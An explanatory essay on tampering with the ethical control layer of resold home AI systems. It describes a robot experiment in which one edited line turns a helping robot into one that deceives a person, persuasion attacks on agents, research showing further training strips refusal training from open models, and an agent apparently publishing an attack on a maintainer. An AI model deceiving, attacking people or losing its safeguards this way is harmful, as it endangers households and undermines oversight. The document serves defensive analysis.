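# Tampering with the ethical control layer of a home AI system after it changes hands

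## Where a home AI system keeps its ethical rules

A home AI system is a speaker, a computer program or a robot that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them inside a household. It may answer questions, order groceries, open locks or carry things. To protect people's safety and rights, makers and owners limit what the system will say or do. The parts that impose these limits make up its ethical control layer. In most products, the limits are spread across text files, trained models, account settings, motor controllers and the maker's own computers rather than held in a single component.

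A home AI system's ethical rules are stored in several places, which starts to matter when the system is sold, inherited or stolen. Here, "new owner" means whoever holds the system next, lawfully or not, and "tampering" means changing its stored rules, software, model or hardware. What tampering can achieve depends first on where each rule is stored, so a new owner may be able to delete or rewrite some rules but not others.

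### One household, one request

In an invented example, a couple with a ten-year-old daughter run an assistant that controls the front door lock, a payment account for groceries and a small wheeled robot with an arm. Under rules set by the couple and the maker, the assistant must not open the door to a stranger while the child is alone, pay more than 50 euros without confirmation on a parent's phone, or move the arm fast near a person. After two years the family moves abroad and sells the whole set to a man who answered an advertisement.

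Products with these abilities exist or are on their way. Amazon (2026) built a hub for locks, lights and thermostats into its $99.99 Echo Dot speaker. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Alexa+ just got a major free update* that Amazon's AI assistant, Alexa+, was also gaining third-party integrations and payment options. 1X gives "Get the door" as an example of a task its home robot, NEO, can do without human help.

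When someone in the hall says, "Let the man at the door in," the rule that governs the request can be stored in any of five places between the spoken words and the door's lock.

The assistant's software turns each spoken request into text and sends it to the model with a set of written instructions. The couple's rule about strangers can be one sentence in those instructions, alongside details such as the name of the family's supermarket. If the assistant runs on a computer in the house, the sentence is in a file on that computer's disk, and a buyer with administrator rights can edit it as ordinary text. If the assistant runs in the cloud, the maker's instructions stay on the maker's machines, and the buyer can change only what the settings menu allows.

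Many systems add a guard model, a separate model or program that checks requests, answers or actions and can block them. In the example, it receives the proposed action (unlock the front door) with a few facts (no adult at home, unknown face) and returns "allow" or "block". Because it is separate, it can still block an action when the main model has gone wrong. But it works only if the surrounding program submits each action to it and enforces the result, so whoever controls that program can bypass the guard. If the guard runs in the house, the buyer controls the program unless some further protection prevents changes to it.

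The main model may also decline by itself, or reply with a question about who the man is. This caution comes from training, which has set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that caution is the likely response. The rule about strangers is not stored as a sentence, so a buyer who has the file of weights cannot find and delete it. With enough time and computing power, he can train the model further, which can weaken the effects of earlier training. He cannot do this if the weights never left the maker's data centre.

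If the request gets through all of this, the command must still reach the lock, which may accept it only from a listed account or together with a code. The bank enforces a ceiling on the payment account, and the robot's motor controller limits its speed and force. These limits work without any understanding of strangers or children, because they restrict what any decision, good or bad, can bring about. The buyer's access to these limits varies after the sale. He normally resets the lock's list of accounts, and he should, since otherwise the previous family can still unlock his house. The bank continues to control the payment ceiling. The motor limits are in the hardware or in firmware, the device's built-in software, which the maker may have protected against changes.

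Of the five places, only the maker's servers are entirely outside the house. The maker can use them to screen requests, suspend an account or send an update that changes any of the other limits. The buyer cannot alter these servers, but he can disconnect the system from them. A cloud assistant's speaker then does very little, while a model that runs in the house may keep working without the maker's supervision.

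### The ethical governor

The guard model resembles an earlier design from robotics, the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described in 2009 for armed military robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) notes that the field generally counts it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. It is named after the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within a safe range. Arkin's module stood between the part of the robot that chose actions and the part that carried them out. When a proposed action involved lethal force, the module turned the available evidence into logical statements and compared them with lists of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoed any action that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. If the action passed, the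 module then searched for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to bystanders.

Arkin's design also addressed who could change the lists. It kept the rules for a single mission in short-term storage and the laws of war in long-term storage. Any change to the laws of war required special two-key permission.

Shim and Arkin (2017), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the ethical governor for healthcare. Their robot attends sessions between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease, whose face may no longer show emotion, and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk. It follows six if-then rules, of which four are prohibitions (yelling, foul language, interrupting, long silence) and two are obligations (the patient stays until the end, and everyone stays safe). To detect yelling, the robot measures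 the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes. The rule fires when the voice exceeds that average by a set margin for longer than a set time.

Each rule in Shim and Arkin's system is a record with seven fields: its type, its source in the clinical literature, a brief description, a full description, a logical condition, a response, and a flag that marks the rule as active. No field records who may change the rule. This omission is reasonable for a research robot under clinical supervision, but it leaves that question open for a robot that people can resell. Arkin had earlier settled the question for soldiers by requiring two keys.

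A governor of this kind also depends on facts it does not produce. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such a module can apply its rules properly only after the machine has sorted people and situations into the right categories, which is hard even for humans when soldiers wear no uniform. A home system has the same difficulty with the man at the door, who could be a plumber, a grandfather or someone with a stolen parcel. Dennis and Fisher use answering the front door as their example of an everyday choice with no ethical side, and on most days it has none. Tampering can therefore stop a rule from protecting anyone without changing its wording. If the new owner adds the man's face to the list of known visitors, the ban on strangers remains in force but no longer applies to him.

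Other groups have since built separate ethical layers, including Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, who used small humanoid Nao robots. Current commercial products mostly spread their limits across several parts of the system, and they differ widely in how much of the ethical control layer is on the device the buyer owns.

### What a buyer takes home

A second-hand Echo Dot contains little of Alexa's ethical control layer. The buyer gets microphones, a chip and a hub that can command locks. Amazon describes two jobs for the chip's AI accelerator: detecting conversation more accurately and filtering background noise. Neither involves deciding whether a door should open. The company does not specify in its announcement where Alexa's language model and its rules run, but presumably they run on Amazon's servers.

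A language model can also run on the device itself. Apple has shipped a small one on its newer iPhones since 2024. The weights are stored on the owner's phone, although the phone's software restricts access to them.

OpenClaw is nearly the opposite of the Echo Dot. It is an open-source agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and people install it on their own machines and talk to it through a messaging service. Willison (2026) reports that the agent in his installation can read, write and edit files, run commands and operate a web browser. Whoever has the computer controls the written instructions, the program around the model and the permissions. If the language model runs at a company that rents out access, the owner has no control over its weights or that company's own checks.

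The home robot NEO has limits in almost every place a system can keep them. 1X sells it for $20,000, or $499 a month, with deliveries in the United States from 2026 and in other markets from 2027. SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes several of the limits. Cooking is blocked entirely at the start. The owner can mark rooms, such as a bedroom, that the robot may not enter. A 1X employee can steer the robot remotely through tasks it has not learned, but only after the owner has scheduled the session and let the employee in by voice or phone. The maker controls the block on cooking, while the owner controls the closed rooms and the consent to remote sessions. After a sale, those choices pass to a new owner, who may live with people who never chose any of the settings. The Robot Report adds that NEO is to gain abilities with every software update, so the maker can still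 change the robot after delivery.

Such robots are not yet common. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* treats 1X's delivery dates as company plans, not as evidence of widespread use. It also reports that robots from Figure, a rival maker, completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. In an early press test of NEO, according to SMARTmania, a human operator controlled every movement, and fetching a bottle of water still took more than a minute. The present concern is therefore speakers and self-run agents, though robots are the case to prepare for. The cheaper robots will reach the second-hand market first, and Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, reports that the Chinese maker Unitree was already shipping its R1 humanoid for $4,900.

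Ingold proposes that regulators sort home AI by physical capability, with stationary speakers in the lowest risk tier and robots with arms two tiers higher. The invented household fits this scheme badly because its speaker, though it has no arms, sends commands to a lock and a robot with an arm.

### The new owner's position

The man who bought the family's assistant has the device at home, which puts him in a far better position than the remote attacker often assumed in discussions of computer security, who has to work quickly and unseen. He can open the case, copy the storage and buy a second unit if he ruins this one. He can work on it in his free time for years, and a failed attempt has few consequences because nobody is watching.

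The new owner often has legal title, and with it a fair claim to do as he likes with his property. The rules that bind the maker were not designed for him. Ingold points out that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's frameworks suit products that stay substantially unchanged after they leave the factory. Contracts tend to bind the original customer. For example, 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* require a person who orders a NEO robot to agree to the company's Terms of Sale before receiving it, but someone who buys the robot from a neighbour doesn't place an order with 1X.

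The new owner may well mean no harm. Payments above 50 euros still require confirmation on a phone that is now in another country, so he has to change that rule to buy a washing machine. He may have no children and find the rule about strangers a nuisance. A safeguard that treats every change as an attack will mostly frustrate people with ordinary reasons like these. But an innocent change can still remove a protection that someone else relied on, such as a visiting niece or a home carer.

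### Tampering and persuasion

People can also get past a rule by persuading the system not to apply it. For example, a man at the door might get the assistant to open it by claiming to be from the fire brigade. Willison pointed out that agents like OpenClaw communicate in plain English, so people and other programs can coax them into malicious behaviour. Persuasion doesn't change the stored rules, so the same assistant may refuse the next caller. It also requires no access to the hardware, so a stranger can try it as well as an owner. Tampering does require access, but its effects survive a restart and apply to everyone who deals with the system afterwards, including people who ask for nothing unusual.

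The boundary between persuasion and tampering is less clear for agents that can edit files, because someone might persuade such an agent to rewrite its own written instructions. It makes sense to classify this as tampering, because it changes the stored rule.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI agent acted on its own or its owner told it to. In February 2026, an account that apparently ran on OpenClaw published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library, after he turned down its contribution. Willison thought the agent might have done this on its own, but added that an owner could easily have prompted it. Shambaugh could not tell which had happened.

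### How a device can detect a change

If the new owner can change a rule, the remaining defence is for the device to detect the change and not run. Cryptography provides the tools for this, and each covers a gap left by the previous one.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. If last night's hash of the rules file differs from this morning's, someone has edited the file. But anybody can calculate a hash, so a buyer who edits the file can compute the new hash and store it in place of the old one.

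Closing that gap requires a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with everyone. Others can't feasibly work out the private key from the public one. For example, the maker keeps the private key in a vault and puts the public key in every speaker it sells.

With the private key the maker can produce a digital signature on the hash of a file, and anyone with the public key can check it:

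signature = Sign(private key, hash(file))

Verify(public key, hash(file), signature) = true or false

A maker can sign the file that contains a rule such as "ask before opening to strangers." If the buyer deletes that line, the signature check fails, and he can't re-sign the file without the maker's private key. A valid signature shows who issued the file and that it has not changed since, but not whether its rules are good.

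The buyer's remaining option is to replace the maker's public key with his own. To guard against this, the device needs a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or fixed code on which all later checks depend. The factory typically writes a hash of the maker's public key into fuses on the chip, each of which can change only once. If the buyer installs his own software with his own key, the chip hashes that key at power-on, finds that it doesn't match the hash in the fuses, and stops the start-up. Verified boot extends this check to each further piece of software before it runs.

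Some secrets must also stay hidden while the device is running. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that the rest of the device's software cannot read or alter, even when that software belongs to the owner. For example, if the TEE holds the front door's unlock code, a program the buyer installs can request that the door be unlocked but cannot read the code.

These techniques do not determine whose key goes into the fuses. On some chips, the first owner can burn in a hash of her own key, although makers of consumer electronics generally keep that control for themselves. Neither choice suits a device that changes hands. If the key is the maker's, the buyer may be unable to change even the phone number for confirmations unless the maker has provided a way. If the key is the family's, its hash stays in the chip after they have moved abroad, and only the family can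 change the rules of the assistant the buyer now owns.

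## Rules written as code or text

The limits that a new owner can change most easily are those written as program code or as text in a file, unless verified boot protects them. A robot experiment shows how small a damaging edit can be. Vanderelst and Winfield first described it in a preprint, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), and then published a peer-reviewed version under the same title (2018). They report the same trials and formula in both versions but are more pessimistic in the second.

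### A shell game with two robots

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a passer-by bets on which cup it is under. Vanderelst and Winfield imagined a passer-by whose robot can see through the cups and points her to the right one. They then built a version of the game with two 60 cm Nao robots, a red one standing in for the human and a blue one acting as her assistant. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, which a player pressed by walking onto them. The correct button counted as a reward and the wrong one as a penalty. At the start of each trial, only the assistant was told which button was correct, and the human set off towards one of them without knowing.

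The robot had an ordinary controller, which made it walk and avoid obstacles. A program that Vanderelst and Winfield call the Ethical Layer ran on top of this controller and went through three steps about once a second.

It first generated five candidate actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.

Next the program predicted where the human and the robot would end up after each action. To guess which button the human wanted, it compared her direction of movement with the direction of each button and chose the one that needed the smaller turn. It then extended both players' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within 0.5 metres of each other, it predicted that both players would stop there to avoid a collision. If the action was pointing, it predicted that the human would believe the robot and go where the robot pointed.

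Finally, the program scored each of the five predicted outcomes and chose the action with the highest score. It imposed that action only if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

### The formula and three ways to use it

The evaluation starts with a separate score for the human and for the robot:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the player's predicted final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. The constant t, set to 0.25, is the distance at which the score is one half. The constant β, set to 10, determines how steeply the score rises around that distance.

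For a player on the wrong button, d is 0, so the exponent is −10 × (0 − 0.25) = 2.5. Since e^2.5 is about 12.2, q is 1/13.2, or about 0.08. At 0.25 metres q is 0.5, at 0.5 metres it is 0.92, and at 1.5 metres it is only about four millionths below 1. The formula therefore works almost like a switch, which counts standing on the wrong button as bad and standing anywhere more than half a metre from it as good.

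The table applies the formula to a case in which the human is walking towards the wrong button. For illustration, it assumes that the buttons are 1.5 metres apart and that the robot is waiting 1 metre from the wrong one.

| Robot's action | Where the human ends up | Human's q | Where the robot ends up | Robot's q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.08 | Starting place | 0.999 |
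| Walk to correct button | Wrong button | 0.08 | Correct button | 1.000 |
| Walk to wrong button | 0.5 m short of it, if the robot arrives first | 0.92 | Wrong button | 0.08 |
| Point to correct button | Correct button | 1.000 | Starting place | 0.999 |
| Point to wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | Starting place | 0.999 |

The program still has to turn each pair of scores into a single number. One line of code does this, and Vanderelst and Winfield wrote it in three ways:

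- Ethical robot: q = the human's q
- Competitive robot: q = the robot's q
- Aggressive robot: q = −(the human's q)

The ethical robot chooses the action with the highest score in the human's column, so it points to the correct button and she changes course. Blocking her way would also keep her off the wrong button, but it scores slightly lower. The competitive robot chooses the highest score in its own column, so it walks to the correct button itself and leaves her to lose. This scores only slightly higher than standing still, because the formula gives points for distance from the wrong button and almost no extra points for reaching the right one.

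For the aggressive robot, the minus sign reverses the ranking of outcomes. An outcome that scored 0.08 now scores −0.08, which is higher than −1, so the best actions are those that leave the human on the wrong button. Three of the five actions do this equally well. Vanderelst and Winfield give no rule for breaking ties, but in their trials the robot did nothing.

When the human starts towards the correct button, the ethical robot leaves her alone. The competitive robot heads for the same button and gets in her way. The aggressive robot points to the wrong button, and she turns round and loses. It gains nothing by this, since it never goes to the correct button itself.

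Apart from that one line, the three robots ran the same code. The aggressive robot was as good as the ethical one at working out where the human was going and how she would react to a hint. Vanderelst and Winfield's central point is that helping someone and harming her require the same ability to predict what she will do.

The edit also left the controller's obstacle avoidance intact, so none of the robots would deliberately walk into the human. The competitive robot could still do harm by blocking her, because she also stopped to avoid a collision.

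### How far the result reaches

The trials took place in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots, and a desktop computer controlled them over WiFi. Vanderelst and Winfield show three replications per condition and report no failure rates. The small number of replications matters little for their main point, since the robots' choices follow from the arithmetic.

A more important limitation is that the red robot, which stood in for the human, was programmed to always follow the blue robot's pointing. A person who had lost twice on a robot's advice might stop taking it, or switch the robot off. The trials show that the altered robot tries to mislead, but they can't show how often it would succeed with people. The blue robot also had information from the outset about which outcome was good for the human. In a home, the good outcome isn't marked on a button, and a program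 with only vague information about what is good for a child would be less precise at bringing about the opposite.

The robot's designers changed a line in a program they had written, so they didn't have to break in. A remote attacker would have to find that line and gain the right to change it, which could be most of the work. The man who bought the family's assistant is much closer to the designers' position, at least if he can read the software and the device accepts his changes.

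Another design by the same pair gives a tamperer less control over the robot. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a Nao robot that they programmed with three laws modelled on Isaac Asimov's fiction. The program predicted whether an action would break a law, and it could only forbid actions, whereas the program in the shell game could also impose them. Someone who alters such a layer is limited to the actions that the rest of the robot proposes, though they can still switch the prohibitions off.

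### Winfield's three risks

In the blog post *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield (2018) lists three practical risks in increasing order of seriousness.

The first is a dishonest maker, who might build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit vulnerable users. Winfield compares this to Volkswagen's 2015 diesel emissions scandal. He sees no technical remedy, only the fear of being found out and pressure from industry standards.

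A second risk is a robot whose ethics settings people can adjust. A user or a support engineer might move the settings outside acceptable limits, by mistake or on purpose. Winfield imagines the rules as a script that the user can open and edit, and he recommends against adjustable settings. However, a household may have good reasons to change a rule.

Hacking is the third risk and, in Winfield's view, the most serious. His example is an attacker who turns a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons by changing their ethics settings. He considers encrypting the rules, or having the robot check them with a secure server, but doubts that either would stop a determined attacker willing to steal the keys.

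The buyer of a used robot doesn't fit neatly into this list. As a user, he can change any adjustable settings. If the settings are closed, he can attempt what Winfield calls hacking, but with physical access to the robot and without a stolen password. The fleet attack changes thousands of machines at once, but the buyer changes only one, so the people at risk are those who live with it or deal with it, unless he passes his altered rules on to other owners.

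By 2018, these risks had given Winfield serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he had written that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. His doubts concern "explicitly" ethical robots, which choose their actions by applying ethical rules. He still wants all robots to be "implicitly" ethical, meaning that they are designed to be unlikely to cause harm but do not reason about ethics. A cash machine that requires a PIN and limits each withdrawal is an example.

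### Are explicit rules uniquely vulnerable?

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) go further, claiming that explicit rules make a robot "uniquely vulnerable" to attack because a small number of rules then determine its behaviour. They accept that people can also hack a robot without such rules, but argue that turning that robot into a weapon is far harder.

The shell game partly supports the argument that an ethical layer makes a robot easier to misuse. Without the Ethical Layer, the blue robot could not decide when to point. An attacker who wanted it to mislead the human would have to write software to recognise where she was going, predict her reaction and choose the most damaging hint. The layer already provides this software, so the attacker only has to add a minus sign.

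But a lot of harm requires no prediction. The buyer's program can let a stranger into the house by sending one command to the lock. Raising one number in the motor controller may be enough to make the robot's arm dangerous, if the maker has left that number open to change. The lock's list of accounts and the arm's speed limit are both examples of the implicit ethics that Winfield prefers, and either can be as short as a line of ethical code. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) treats any customisation of a robot's behaviour as a possible way in for an attacker. It proposes a hierarchy in which basic protective behaviours, such as not overheating, take priority over the user's tasks.

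To maximise its takings, a sales robot could model its customers' wishes as closely as an ethical robot would, and a changed objective would redirect that skill just as easily. A small edit is so powerful because these machines combine good predictions about people with a short, editable statement of what to aim for, such as a set of explicit ethical rules.

Cave et al. (2019) take the objection further in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, pointing out that many machines without ethical reasoning can already be corrupted, so refusing to build ethical reasoning will not solve the problem. They add that such reasoning might even make existing systems more resilient, but they give no example. They also allow that Vanderelst and Winfield may be right that it is especially vulnerable.

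In his contribution to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Winfield defends a different version of the claim. He concedes that "any robot can be hacked" but argues that ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because the consequences of compromising their rules are so dangerous. His earlier argument was about how easily someone could cause damage, whereas this one is about how much damage they could cause. That depends largely on what the machine can control, so an assistant that operates a lock, a bank account and a robot arm is dangerous if someone malicious takes it over, wherever its rules are stored.

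"Uniquely vulnerable" is therefore too strong. The same contribution is more convincing in its narrower claim that a few lines of ethical code are a "single point of vulnerability" for anyone who can edit them. But short code also helps the defender, because a maker can hash and sign one short file far more easily than she can protect behaviour spread across a large program. Leaving explicit rules out of a home assistant would not remove the abilities that make it dangerous, because people buy it for those same abilities to understand what they say and anticipate what they want.

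### From a line of code to an instruction file

Many current assistants keep their written rules in ordinary sentences. *Agent runtime*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, lists several "user-editable files". AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona, boundaries and tone, and USER.md a profile of the user. When a new session begins, OpenClaw copies their contents into the system prompt, the text a model receives before any request. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by the research group Bau Lab, changes to these files take effect without the need to compile or install anything.

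The buyer therefore needs even less skill than Vanderelst and Winfield did. If he deletes the family's rule about strangers, the assistant can still control the lock, just as the blue robot could still make predictions.

He may also remove the rule without noticing. OpenClaw advises users to keep operating rules in AGENTS.md and to reserve SOUL.md for voice, stance and style, but its documentation also lists "boundaries" as part of SOUL.md. A buyer who finds the assistant too stiff and replaces SOUL.md with something funnier could delete a safety rule along with the old tone.

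The agent keeps running when a file is emptied, because OpenClaw skips blank files. If most of the standard files are missing, it inserts a line saying so and continues. In engineering terms, the written rules "fail open", meaning the system runs without them when they are gone. OpenClaw also shortens very large files before passing them to the model, so a rule in a file that has grown too long may not reach the model unless the agent opens the full version.

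A written rule against tampering has the same weakness. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses science fiction to improve robot behaviour, includes a rule that the robot will "report and disclose any attempts to manipulate my programming". This could help against a visitor who tries to talk the robot into changing its own files, but it does nothing against an owner who edits the file while the robot is off, because he can delete the rule along with the rest.

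An edit to an instruction file controls behaviour less firmly than the edit in the shell game did. The Nao robot's choice depended on the number q. If the gap between the scores was large enough, the robot carried out the action with the highest score, and no other part of the program checked whether the scoring made sense. OpenClaw describes the safety guardrails in its system prompt as advisory, which means they guide the model's behaviour but do not enforce a policy. The family's rule about strangers was therefore less binding than a line of code even before the sale.

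The same looseness can also work against the buyer, because the model that reads his file has limits from its training. If he replaces the rule with its opposite, telling the assistant to let strangers in whenever a child is alone, the model may refuse or ask what he means. The blue robot had no comparable safeguard against a minus sign in its code. How much a model resists depends on its training, which editing the file does not change.

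OpenClaw relies on other mechanisms for firm limits. The operator can restrict which tools the agent may use, require a person's approval before it runs a command, confine its programs to a closed-off part of the computer, and list the accounts that may send it messages. Editing AGENTS.md doesn't remove these limits, and even the file's section on tools is only guidance that doesn't affect which tools exist. But OpenClaw is designed to let the operator disable the firm limits, and after the sale the operator is the buyer. The limits can protect him from a misbehaving agent, but they protect other people only as long as he leaves them on.

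Trained caution also can't replace a family's own rules. A model may have learned to be careful about children and strangers in general, but not that this household wanted a parent to confirm payments above 50 euros. If that rule was only in the instruction file, removing the file removes the rule.

The files also supply facts that the model's caution depends on. The family's profile mentioned their daughter, but the buyer's reasonably mentions no children. When his niece is staying and someone rings the bell, the model may have nothing to indicate that a child is in the house.

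## Rules trained into the model

Deleting the family's rule about strangers does not remove the caution trained into the model. But a buyer who has the weights can train the model further until that caution fades, or replace the model.

### How a refusal gets into the weights

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights produce a probability for every possible next token, based on the text so far. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights on an enormous body of text until the model predicts it well. The model learns grammar, facts and a lot about how people behave. At this point it will continue a text about burglary as readily as one about baking.

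Safety training comes afterwards and is much shorter. Developers assemble requests that the model should decline, with examples of good refusals, or they ask people to rank several of its answers. A program then changes each weight slightly:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how fast the error on the training examples would grow if that weight increased, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. One round of changes is a step. After many steps, the model will probably refuse a request for a weapon, and it is likely to answer "let the man in" with a question about the visitor.

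A new owner who holds the weights can apply the same formula to examples he chooses, and the probabilities will move towards those examples instead. A signature on the weights file would reveal the change, but nothing in the weights prevents it.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference this makes. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models whose weights anyone can download. They recorded how often each model complied with dangerous requests, for example about biological weapons. They also recorded how accurately it answered harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and multiplied the two:

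effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

On the biology questions, most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without safeguards, they complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives a model with 85% accuracy a score of about 0.04 at 5% compliance and about 0.81 at 95%. Refusal training had left the knowledge in place, and the larger models had more of it. This score is only an estimate, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones.

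### Defences against further training

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make trained refusals last, but have often been too optimistic about them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. Tests by other researchers supported only several hundred steps.

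Hossain and colleagues therefore built a common test and applied it to 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of one Llama model with a defence added. All 21 have 8 billion weights or fewer, small enough for a home system. At two bytes per weight, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, and compression can reduce that to about 4.

The test covered nine kinds of tampering. Two trained the model further on harmless material, as an owner might do to adapt an assistant to his work. Six trained it further on harmful material, and one disturbed its internal calculations while it ran.

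StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. Hossain and colleagues measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. This excluded models too damaged to be useful assistants, such as a Qwen model whose score fell from 59% to 18% when it was pushed as far as possible towards harmful answers.

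For each model and each kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and reported the most harmful result. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size did not protect a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which reached 0.93 in a smaller trial.

Harmless training did less damage. The undefended Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 after it and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. Each figure comes from the worst of 40 settings, so a buyer who trains his assistant once on his own letters will probably see a smaller effect. The assistant may still lose some of its caution without the buyer intending or noticing it.

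Seven published defences performed poorly when Hossain and colleagues built each of them into three models. Four left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended figure on two of those models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, damaged the Llama models so badly that their MMLU-Pro scores fell from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet malicious training still brought the average harm score to at least 0.70. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The version that TAR's developers released did better, with a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

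Some defences worked against weak tampering. When testers allowed at most 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training material harmful, a well-tuned version of the defence Booster reduced one Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that trains models for its customers could enforce such limits, but someone who has the weights at home can train for longer. Against full-strength training, the same defence left the score at 0.82 or higher.

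### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also intervene earlier by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining text. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that later training rarely changes what a model can do. Instead, they argued, it mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, and a little more training brings those abilities back. That extra training can't recover a fact the model never learned.

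In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training text to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. The filter passed any document with two or more specialist terms to a small classifier, which separated dangerous material from ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded all such documents, a little over 8% of the pretraining text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

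The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times more than earlier defences had.

Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a defence that scrambles a model's internal handling of dangerous topics it has already learned.

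O'Brien and colleagues ran these tests on filtered models they had built themselves, and the record of earlier defences is a reason to wait for outsiders to repeat them. The researchers point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, since the research datasets and tests they drew on had cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also weaker than other open models of similar size and had not been trained as chat assistants.

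Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing facts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text. A wrongdoer may gain little in such cases, because someone who can find the right document can also read it.

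### Why household conduct is different

An assistant needs no specialist knowledge to do harm in a home. It can let a stranger in by sending the lock the same command it sends for the owner every evening. It can spy on a lodger if it has a microphone and can summarise a conversation. To deceive someone, it has to guess what she believes, and the blue robot in the shell game could do that with a few lines of geometry.

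Filtering everything about doors, secrets and lies from the training data would remove most novels and much of the news. It would also weaken the protection, since an assistant trained without examples of lying could hardly detect an impostor claiming to be from the fire brigade. The filter would still achieve little, because a home assistant receives the missing facts in normal use, through instructions that list the devices it can control and explain how to use them.

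The experiments fit this distinction but don't prove it. Two other research groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data and found that the models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found that they weren't consistently more resistant to further training. They hypothesise that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which don't depend on precise facts.

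A home AI's trained caution consists mostly of refusals, which tampering removes easily. The harmful requests in these experiments were for text, and none of the experiments involved a lock or a robot arm. The result probably applies to physical actions too, because developers train a model to refuse an action the same way they train it to refuse an answer. Refusals of household actions could be even more fragile than refusals of text requests. A request for a nerve agent looks dangerous by itself, but "open the door" is dangerous only when a child is alone, so the model has to take the surroundings into account before it has a reason to refuse.

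### Could a model recognise a thief?

A maker could also train a model to respond to who controls it and to stop helping if someone stole it. The nearest published guidance is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. It tells the model to give weight to instructions from Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Its highest priority is that the model not undermine human oversight, chiefly Anthropic's ability to correct the model through "appropriate and legitimate channels". It also warns that malicious people may corrupt a model's values.

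The document covers models that Anthropic offers as a service, so a household buyer would not normally hold their weights. But Anthropic has released the text for anyone to use, and the maker of a home model could borrow from it. When a model suspects wrongdoing, the guidance favours raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic action. A home assistant trained this way might refuse to unlock doors or make payments for a suspected thief, but would not trap him inside.

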